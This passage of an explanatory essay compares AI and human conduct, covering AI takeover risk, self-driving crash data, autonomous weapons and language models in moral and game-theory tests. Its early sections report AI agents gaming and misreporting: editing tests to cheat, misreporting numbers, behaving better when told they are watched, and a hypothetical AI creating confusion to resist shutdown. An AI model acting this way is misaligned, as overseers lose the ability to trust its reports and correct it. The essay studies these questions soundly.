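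By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

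Field connects this warning to reward hacking. Training gives AI systems an incentive to get a high score rather than to help people, and as they become more complex, they learn to game the scoring. An agent that can edit its tests may cheat by editing them. A far more capable agent might deceive or control the people who score it, and reward hacking would then start to look like takeover.

This goes far beyond faking a compiler. The habit of cheating would have to carry over from programming tasks to dealings with people, and the agent would have to be able to overpower them. Christiano's probabilities are an expert's judgement about all of this, and nobody could calculate them from cheating rates.

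Falling cheating rates are good news, but they don't settle whether AI systems will behave worse than people. According to Patel, Christiano thinks better scoring will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach alone is more likely than not to keep superintelligence under human control. One problem is that more skilful cheating is harder to detect. When peralice tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the model cheated in only about 10% of runs. Some of those looked like grader errors, but closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

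### How close is close enough

An AI system that never games a test will still act on whatever values it has learned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future shaped by almost-human values could be worthless. In one of his examples, which Grace discusses, a machine that shares all our values except our dislike of repetition might fill the future with a single perfect moment, repeated over and over.

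Grace replies that a system that learns human values from many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong than to leave one value out. A face without a nose looks terrible, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom.

An AI system's values may be good enough even if they are slightly wrong. People's values differ, and would probably still differ after a lot of reflection, so human values cover a range rather than a single point. If an AI system's values fall within that range, Grace argues, a future it decides should be no worse in expectation than one that some other human decides. People also learn many of their values from examples, and developers could give an AI system more examples than any child gets.

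A toy calculation shows how both of them could be right. Suppose a society can divide 100 units of effort between safety and freedom, and that the value of the result is the two amounts multiplied together, because neither is worth much without the other. The best division is 50 and 50, which gives 2,500. Now take two machines that have each learned this slightly wrongly:

- One understands that people need both but cares a little too much about safety, so it chooses 55 and 45. The result is 2,475, a loss of 1%.
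- The other adds the amounts instead of multiplying them, and counts a unit of safety as worth 1% more than a unit of freedom. It puts all 100 units into safety and none into freedom, so the result is 0.

The two machines would agree about many everyday choices, since both favor gains in safety that don't reduce freedom and gains in freedom that don't reduce safety. A developer could not tell from examples of such choices which machine they had built.

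Yudkowsky's fear comes true only if training gets something essential wrong and the system pursues what it does value hard enough to sacrifice everything else before anyone corrects it. Grace's hope requires that the errors stay small even in situations unlike those in training, and that the system act on the values it has learned. The comparison with faces is weaker on this second point, because a program that generates good faces has done all that anyone wanted, whereas a model can correctly identify what people want and still do something else. The agents that pointed out the shortcut and then took it seem to have done this.

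Grace also acknowledges that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the right values until it is free to act on its own. Such a system's real values could be almost anything.

### What holds people back

Some people have very cruel values, but most of them never do anything terrible because it would not be in their interests. Grace therefore describes a second, larger region of values, which would be dangerous in an unrestrained agent but which incentives can stop from causing harm. This region is probably smaller for more capable agents. How much smaller depends on which human restraints still work on them.

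**Punishment.** Suppose a clerk could steal $10,000 but, if caught, would have to return it and lose another $90,000 in wages and fines. Stealing pays on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. An agent that cares only about finishing its current task has no future wages or retirement to lose, so the threat of punishment does little to deter it. An agent with long-term goals has something to lose, but if it is capable enough, it may be able to get its chance of being caught below 10%.

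In one respect, developers have more power over AI than a court has over a criminal. They can switch an agent off or retrain it, which works even if the agent doesn't fear it. But they have to notice the misconduct in time and still control the computers it runs on.

The newest AI models may be starting to behave better when told that they are being observed. In a test with an obvious opportunity to cheat, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the test measured agents' behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made hardly any difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the result tentative. If it holds up, observation restrains newer models better than older ones, but it also makes tests less informative about how models behave when nothing suggests they are being observed. Christiano raises a similar worry in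 *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), saying that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants.

Colleagues' disapproval can keep a person honest, and it can have some of this effect on AI agents too. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat, but only 18 did when an honest teammate posted a warning. Seeing others cheat had at least as strong an effect. GPT-5.6 Luna agents, which seldom cheated when working alone, did so 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted.

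Although an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the team's records still cheated. A human employee who saw a colleague get caught might learn to behave, but these agents had also just seen code that passed a test no honest solution could pass. People copy rule-breaking too, as Vaid notes, so agents share this weakness with us.

Even a dictator needs other people, including soldiers who will follow orders and farmers who will grow food. AI systems currently depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and for permission to do almost anything. Grace thinks that writers on AI risk often underrate this dependence. Power comes mostly from a society's shared knowledge and cooperation, which is why a genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across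 the ocean. People could refuse to give AI systems money, legal rights or positions of authority, which might leave even a very intelligent system with little power.

That restraint is strong today, but it depends on both how capable AI systems are and what people choose to hand over to them. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that a system that still needs people could recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the system could create so much confusion that ordinary people could not tell whether they were seeing a dangerous AI or a government abusing one.

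People can also come to depend on AI agents. If a city's power grid, hospitals and payroll all rely on them, switching the agents off would immediately hurt residents, so officials might tolerate a good deal of misconduct before doing it.

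## Robots compared with human drivers and soldiers

Driving is the best test of whether machines behave better than people. Police have recorded human crashes for decades, governments estimate how far people drive, and US law requires companies to report their self-driving cars' crashes. Robots have begun to pick targets in war, but nobody has published a comparable count of how often soldiers or machines break the rules.

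### Building a human baseline

The basic measure of driving safety is crashes per million miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. Most of the effort goes into making the two rates comparable.

The human baseline for robotaxis has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi company records a crash whenever one of its cars is involved, so the fair human figure is one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure would make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

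Location matters even more, since Waymo's human baseline for crashes with an injury is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Crash rates also vary within a city. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that Waymo's San Francisco cars began in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch they moved into denser areas, and the human baseline for the streets they used rose to more than 30% above that average. Waymo therefore calculates its baselines from police records and mileage in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

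Waymo has had to report even slight contact, and in 41% of its reported collisions both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. People rarely report such minor collisions to the police, so the useful comparisons are of crashes severe enough to injure someone or set off an airbag.

People don't report all their crashes either. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, which would make the true human rate about 1.47 times the recorded one (100/68). Waymo applies this correction to its baseline for injury crashes, but not to its baselines for airbag deployments or serious injuries. The correction helps Waymo a little, since without it the 82% reduction in injury crashes reported below would be about 74%.

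### What the crash data show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, they were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer that set off an airbag, and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone. These figures count every crash, whoever was at fault. For crashes with any injury, the reductions differ a good deal by type:

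| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. A count of three is consistent with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8. If we treat the human rate as exactly known, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

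Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and in most of them another vehicle seems to have hit the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* covers six months of reports and lists 45 crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In 24 of them the Waymo wasn't moving, and in another 7 a vehicle hit it from behind.

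Waymo has an interest in these results, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made one in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. They read accounts of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They judged that 78% would not have been reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes that people would or might have reported. Its rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) than the human rate of 4.06.

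Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's rate of running into the vehicle ahead was 91% lower than the human rate. Its rate of being hit from behind was only 40% lower, and the interval for that figure just includes no difference. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to more than three times as high. Waymo's later and larger count, in the table above, suggests that the cyclist result was due to chance.

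The two studies found similar reductions in injuries, 81% and 82%, although their estimates of how often people crash differ. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate of the human rate. They used the whole urbanized area and didn't adjust for the streets Waymo uses or for unreported crashes. They were also stricter about which Waymo crashes to count, which lowered Waymo's rate as well. In San Francisco alone, the choice of baseline makes a difference, with a reduction in injury crashes of 76% in their data and 90% in Waymo's.

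### What the comparison leaves out

Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Teoh and colleagues found that nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer, but empty driving also exposes other people to traffic without taking anyone where they want to go. A car that drives three miles to collect a passenger for a two-mile trip exposes everybody else to five miles of traffic.

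Whether robotaxis reduce injuries therefore depends on what they replace. If they have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, replacing private cars with them reduces injuries unless they drive more than about five and a half miles for each mile of human driving they remove. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk removes no human driving, so it adds a small risk.

The results may not carry over to other roads or other companies. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report crashes. Its findings match the pattern in Waymo's data, but a company could have a favorable mix of crash types and still crash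 far too often. Cruise, a rival, stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

Crash data also miss bad driving that hurts nobody. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about twenty times, and Waymo recalled its software. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so a fault like this affects them all, unlike one human driver's bad habit.

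Even with these caveats, the machine does much better than human drivers on ordinary injury crashes in these cities. Insurers' researchers started from a different baseline and found much the same thing, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

### Deaths are too rare to settle quickly

Nobody can yet say as much about deaths. A good record may be due to luck, and it takes a longer record to rule that out when the event is rarer.

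Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* on each trial. Its chance of completing *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. We can rule out any *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. The limit is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*. So after *n* trials with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A surgeon whose first 30 operations all went well could still have a failure rate of almost 10%.

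In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

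Waymo has now driven that far. Waymo (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles at the end of March, and it added roughly 50 million in the next three months, so it must have passed 275 million in early July. But people have died in crashes involving its cars. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025, when a Tesla going about 95 mph hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, killing a 27-year-old man. That September, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), a motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn. Another car then ran over the motorcyclist and drove off.

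It would be hard to blame the Waymo for either death, but the human baseline also includes deaths in crashes where the driver was blameless, so a fair comparison has to count these two. If they were the only ones, the 3 in 3/*n* becomes 6.3, and the upper limit after 271 million miles is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

But their rate isn't well matched to Waymo's streets. It covers all American roads and counts deaths, whereas the other comparisons here count vehicles. Teoh and colleagues' records include 4,895 human involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, and there would be about a 6% chance of two or fewer. The evidence leans towards fewer deaths but falls just short of the usual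 5% threshold, and one more fatal crash would weaken it a lot. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test deaths separately.

Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the self-driving cars about 99, and chance alone often shifts a count that size by ten in either direction. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo would take half a century to drive that far.

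The calculation also assumes that the same driver covers all the miles. Waymo keeps changing its software and pools the results, so some of its record comes from versions it has since replaced. Even a long clean record doesn't guarantee that the next update will be safe. In Ladkin (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange between safety engineers, Phil Koopman calls the RAND paper dated and lists reasons to doubt that cars that pass such a test are acceptably safe.

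### The driver the law has in mind

Teoh and colleagues warn that a self-driving car is not necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than the average human driver. Drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers raise the human average. Kalra and Paddock cite federal figures showing that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers account for only a small share of miles driven, sober drivers may have a death rate up to 40% below average, and a self-driving car with a rate only 20% below average would be more dangerous than a sober driver.

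Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds self-driving cars to a higher standard than the average driver meets. It requires the government to write safety principles under which these cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads will be safer than they would otherwise have been. The "careful and competent" standard comes from existing law, which defines the offence of careless driving as driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Courts hold learners to the same standard, though few drivers meet it on every journey.

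A standard like this is hard to turn into a number because nobody records how many miles careful people drive. One approach is to model a careful driver instead. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, includes a model of a competent and careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to notice a danger and then 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, a car travels 19 metres in that time. If this driver could have avoided hitting a car that cut in, the system should avoid it too. Waymo tests its software in simulation using a similar model of a driver who is sober and looking at the danger.

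Germany's ethics commission on automated driving chose the lower standard in 2017, saying that governments should license such systems only if they promise less harm than human drivers cause. In the United States, Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety offices (GHSA), complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers* that we have expected self-driving cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that people cause.

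He has a point, since people die when a safer car is delayed. The average driver is the right comparison for deciding whether a switch to robotaxis would reduce injuries, but the careful driver is a better guide to what a company owes the people its cars might hit, because a careful driver does not pass a stopped school bus, even when no child is getting off. Waymo's injury crash rate is far enough below that of human drivers to meet either standard.

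### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made a similar argument about war in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He expected robots to behave better in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbid attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Arkin thought robots could follow these rules more reliably because they don't get angry or frightened, and because they may eventually have sensors that are better than human eyes and ears.

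He also pointed out that people under stress see what they expect to see. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

His best argument is that a robot doesn't need to shoot in self-defence, because an army can replace it. When a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a soldier has seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb or a frightened family, and may die waiting to find out, whereas a robot can wait.

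To show how badly soldiers behave, Arkin relied on an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines that an Army mental health team carried out in Iraq in 2006. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians by needlessly damaging their property or hitting or kicking them. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. More than a third would allow torture to get important information. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines said they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

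Troops who were very angry were about twice as likely to report mistreating civilians, and those who had lost a comrade also reported more violations. That fits Arkin's view that emotions cause much of the misconduct. But other answers suggest that clearer instructions from leaders would be a cheaper remedy than robots. More than a quarter of the soldiers, and a third of the Marines, did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made clear that they must not mistreat civilians.

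Arkin designed a program, the "ethical governor", to sit between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. He named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It works roughly like this:

1. The software turns what the sensors detect into statements, for example that the target is a tank or that there is a hospital within range of the blast.
2. It compares these with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war. If the attack would break any of them, the robot may not fire.
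3. It looks for an order or rule of engagement that requires the attack. Without one, the robot still may not fire.
4. It tries different weapons and aiming points to find the one that does the least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if even that harm is out of proportion to the target's military value.

A robot that can't complete the checks holds its fire by default. In a simulation, Arkin's team had the governor refuse to attack a group of fighters gathered at a cemetery. They based this on a real event in 2006, when Americans watching a similar gathering in Afghanistan through a drone's camera held their fire, so the governor matched what people had already done.

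### Replies to Arkin

The governor's later steps are reliable only if the statements it starts from are true. A map can show where a hospital is, but no sensor detects whether a man is a civilian. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, objected that the law defines civilians mainly as people who are not fighters, so programmers have no description of a civilian to give the machine. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch gave the example of a mother who runs towards a soldier while shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A person would probably understand the scene, but a robot might detect two armed figures and somebody charging at it.

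Modern AI systems can interpret a scene like that far better than the software of 2012 could. But when fighters are rare, even an accurate system can flag more civilians than fighters. Suppose 100 fighters live among 9,900 civilians, and a system recognizes 95% of the fighters and mistakes 5% of the civilians for fighters. It will flag 95 fighters and 495 civilians, so 84% of the people it flags will be civilians. Soldiers who tried to identify fighters by appearance would have the same problem. They often wait until somebody shoots at them, which is much better evidence. A robot could follow that rule too, and could take the risk of waiting longer.

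But a drone with a human pilot can also wait before firing. The pilot sits miles away and has no need to shoot in self-defence, so an army can have the advantage at Arkin's checkpoint without letting a machine decide when to shoot. Letting the machine decide adds speed and allows the weapon to keep working when the enemy jams the radio link. Both give armies a reason to want autonomous weapons, but neither makes the weapons less likely to harm civilians.

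In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use weapons that make their own choices, because nobody could be held responsible if one killed prisoners. The programmers could not have predicted the killing, the commander did not order it, and punishing the robot would be meaningless. Sparrow argued that war is acceptable only if somebody can answer for such deaths.

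Law can close part of this gap. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes a company answerable for how its self-driving cars behave, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the car's mistakes. A state could likewise hold a commander or manufacturer responsible for what a robot does, though it might not want to, and fining a manufacturer is a poor response to a massacre. Still, the record of holding human soldiers accountable is not good either. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges.

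Sharkey and others also objected that Arkin compared real soldiers with a robot nobody had built. The soldiers in the survey were tired, angry and in some cases badly led, while the governor had worked only in simulations that supplied the facts about the target. If the same army used the robot, the officers who failed to tell their troops to respect civilians would choose its prohibitions and decide how certain it must be before it fires. Human soldiers also sometimes try to stop atrocities, as an American helicopter pilot did at My Lai in 1968 when he landed between the villagers and the soldiers who were killing them. Arkin wanted robots to be able to refuse unlawful orders, but the people who write a robot's prohibitions can also remove them.

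The survey reports what troops said about their attitudes and conduct, but not how many times they met civilians or opened fire, so it can't serve as a human baseline in the way that crash records do. Without those counts, even a perfect record of a robot's errors couldn't be compared with a human error rate. Arkin accepted some of this criticism, and by 2013 he supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet the standard he had set.

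### Autonomous weapons in use

Weapons that pick their own targets predate this debate. Since 1980, the US Navy's Phalanx gun has been able to detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, and Israel's Harpy, from the 1990s, circles an area and dives on any radar it detects. The targets of these weapons are easy to tell from civilians, but such weapons still make mistakes. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, running largely automatically, shot down a British and an American jet and killed three airmen. The soldiers supervising the batteries could have stopped them but had only moments to judge whether the computer was right.

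Attacks on people are harder to document. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether a drone had killed anyone while operating that way.

In Ukraine, both sides have fitted attack drones with software that takes over for the last part of the flight, usually after a person has picked the target, so that jamming can't stop the attack. Ukrainian intelligence said in 2025 that one Russian model, the V2U, could also search for targets by itself. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures count every drone that hit what it was aimed at, including any that were aimed at the wrong person.

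People can also formally approve decisions that a machine has, in practice, made. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted unnamed intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they had often spent about 20 seconds approving a target, mostly to check that it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked each target independently. If the officers' account is right, human approval of each strike did little to reduce the system's error rate.

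## Language models compared with people in moral judgement and games

Researchers have mostly compared language models with people by giving both the same moral questions or games, because language models have no equivalent of the crashes per million miles used to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Raters tend to like the models' answers to moral questions. In games, the results depend heavily on the model. When people have told models to cheat, the models have obeyed far more often than human helpers did.

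### Explaining why robbery is wrong

A computer passes Alan Turing's test if a judge who questions it can't tell its answers from a person's. The philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version, in which the judge says which of two answers to a moral question is better. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*.

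In one study, 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why ten acts, ranging from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. For each act, the researchers paired the best student answer with GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 American adults compared the two answers in each pair without knowing that a computer had written any of them.

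The adults rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students', but no more compassionate. The gap was often small. For each quality, Aharoni and colleagues counted the pairs in which a participant preferred GPT-4's answer and subtracted those in which the participant preferred the student's. The median score was 3 out of 10 for intelligence and 1 for both virtue and trustworthiness.

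When the participants learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of them identified the computer's answer more than half the time. Most said they recognized it by its word choice and length. Although the researchers had told GPT-4 to be brief, its answers averaged 405 characters, while the students' averaged 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that writing style accounts for the higher ratings.

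The questions were also easy. Nearly everybody agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so the test mostly measured how well each writer could explain a verdict the reader already agreed with.

### Competing with an advice columnist

Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people to rate advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*. The raters compared Appiah's advice with that of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. The Decoder reports that they found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised readers to be skeptical of such results, given how difficult the column's questions are.

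GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of Appiah's answers, because the *Times* published part of the sample before the model's training cutoff. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* by using 20 dilemmas that appeared after GPT-4's release. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style, and didn't tell participants who had written what. Participants found GPT-4's advice more useful in 57% of their choices. The figure was 59.6% among people recruited online, 55.5% among experts in ethics and 51.3% among business students. Only the online group's preference was statistically distinguishable from an even split, and just 11 experts took part in this comparison.

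A second experiment tested whether 642 people would accept advice from a machine. Those who saw only the dilemmas preferred ChatGPT to a human expert 27% of the time. Those who read both pieces of advice, labelled by source, found ChatGPT's more useful 47% of the time. Hiding the labels raised this to 54%. The difference between 27% and 47% is harder to interpret, because the first group said whose advice they would want and the second said which advice was more useful.

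News of this work spread in July 2026, when Penn Today, the university's news site, published *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*. But the researchers collected their first ratings in 2023, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The results are therefore dated, though there is little reason to think newer models write worse advice.

Penn Today also reports Appiah's explanation that the AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average". For a question about a friend's affair, an average of what thoughtful people have written may be very good advice. Such an average would have given worse advice about slavery in a society that approved of slavery. Persuasiveness may matter less than Appiah suggests, since people seem to take moral advice without paying much attention to the argument. In an experiment with 1,269 people, *Justification optional* found that they accepted a chatbot's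 advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whether or not they thought it came from a human adviser.

A model that has learned the average view can also exaggerate it. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decide whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't spare everyone. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* gave many models the same kind of dilemma. GPT-4 mostly had the same preferences as people, but much stronger ones. The published figures imply that people spared the larger group about 80% of the time and GPT-4 more than 95% of the time. That difference may well be an improvement, but GPT-4 also exaggerated a slight human preference for sparing women over men, from about 55% of the time to about 70%.

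### Giving away imaginary money

Economists study generosity with the dictator game. One player receives $100 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish player gives nothing.

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, had two versions of ChatGPT play this game and five others, and compared their choices with records of 88,595 people, mostly students, from more than 50 countries. ChatGPT played each role 30 times. In this game, the version based on GPT-4 gave away exactly half every time. Many people kept everything, but neither version ever did. Across the six games, both versions chose roughly as if the other player's winnings mattered as much as their own.

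People's choices varied, so Mei and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT played like a human by comparing its choices with those of individual people. They repeatedly drew one choice from each at random and checked which was more common among people. By this measure, GPT-4 seemed more typically human than a random human did. But a player who always makes the most common choice can never lose such a test, even though no real group of people behaves like that. When University of Michigan staff announced the study, they similarly said that ChatGPT's preferences cover a much narrower range than people's.

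The bigger problem is that ChatGPT had nothing to lose by giving away half of an imaginary $100. The researchers couldn't pay it, so they asked what it would do. Both versions also became more generous when the researchers said that somebody would observe their choices. People often do too, but the change suggests that the models had learned which answer looks good.

Other studies of the same models have found mixed results. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) collects earlier comparisons, including one in which GPT-3.5 played bargaining games much as people do, while GPT-4 was more coldly rational than people.

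### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. These are the points that Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 3, they get 3 | You get 0, they get 5 |
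| **You defect** | You get 5, they get 0 | You both get 1 |

Defecting always gets you more: 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. But if you both reason this way, you each get 1, when you could have had 3 by both cooperating.

Playing repeatedly gives you a reason to cooperate, because the other player can punish you in the next round. If everyone knows that round ten is the last, that reason disappears in round ten. Nothing you do in round nine can then affect round ten, so you have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and so on back to the start. But Affonso cites experiments in which 10–20% of people still cooperate in the last round.

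The older ChatGPT models looked kinder than people in this game too. Mei and colleagues found that 45% of people cooperated in the first round, while the two versions of ChatGPT did so 77% and 92% of the time. Newer models vary widely. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers, playing against one another and against simple programs. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play once, but that figure isn't closely comparable because Affonso's games lasted ten rounds and some of the opponents were programs that always defect.

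Cooperation depended more on the developer than on the model's size. Anthropic's four larger models each cooperated 69–72% of the time. Google's models rose from 8% to 57% over several generations, while OpenAI's small models fell from 50% to 1.5%. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. A business that replaced its negotiating agent with a newer model could therefore get one that cooperates much more or much less often, and the usual capability scores would not reveal the change.

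A model's average cooperation rate can also hide what it does when nobody can punish it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro began by cooperating 87% of the time and stayed above 54% through round nine, which would have made it look more trustworthy than most people. In round ten, when it could no longer be punished, it never cooperated.

Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may not have worked backwards from the end of the game.

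*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) makes the generous interpretation harder to believe. It tested nine models in one-round versions of the game. Eight of the nine, including a Claude model, defected essentially every time, and the exception was the older GPT-4o. So recent models seem to cooperate less than people do when the game has only one round.

Most of the models changed their behaviour when they were told how similar the other player was to them. If the other player is certain to choose as you do, the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each, so cooperating makes sense even for a selfish player. Six of the models cooperated more as the stated similarity rose, and always cooperated when it was 100%. The GPT model defected however similar the other player was. Claude's cooperation peaked at 70% when the similarity was 80%, then fell to zero.

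Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five small models that anyone can download over 100 rounds of the game. When partners kept changing, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time.

We therefore can't say that language models in general cooperate more or less than people. More cooperation isn't always better, either. Two shops that agree to keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. If AI agents cooperate mainly with agents like themselves, people outside that group may have reason to worry.

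### Asking a machine to cheat

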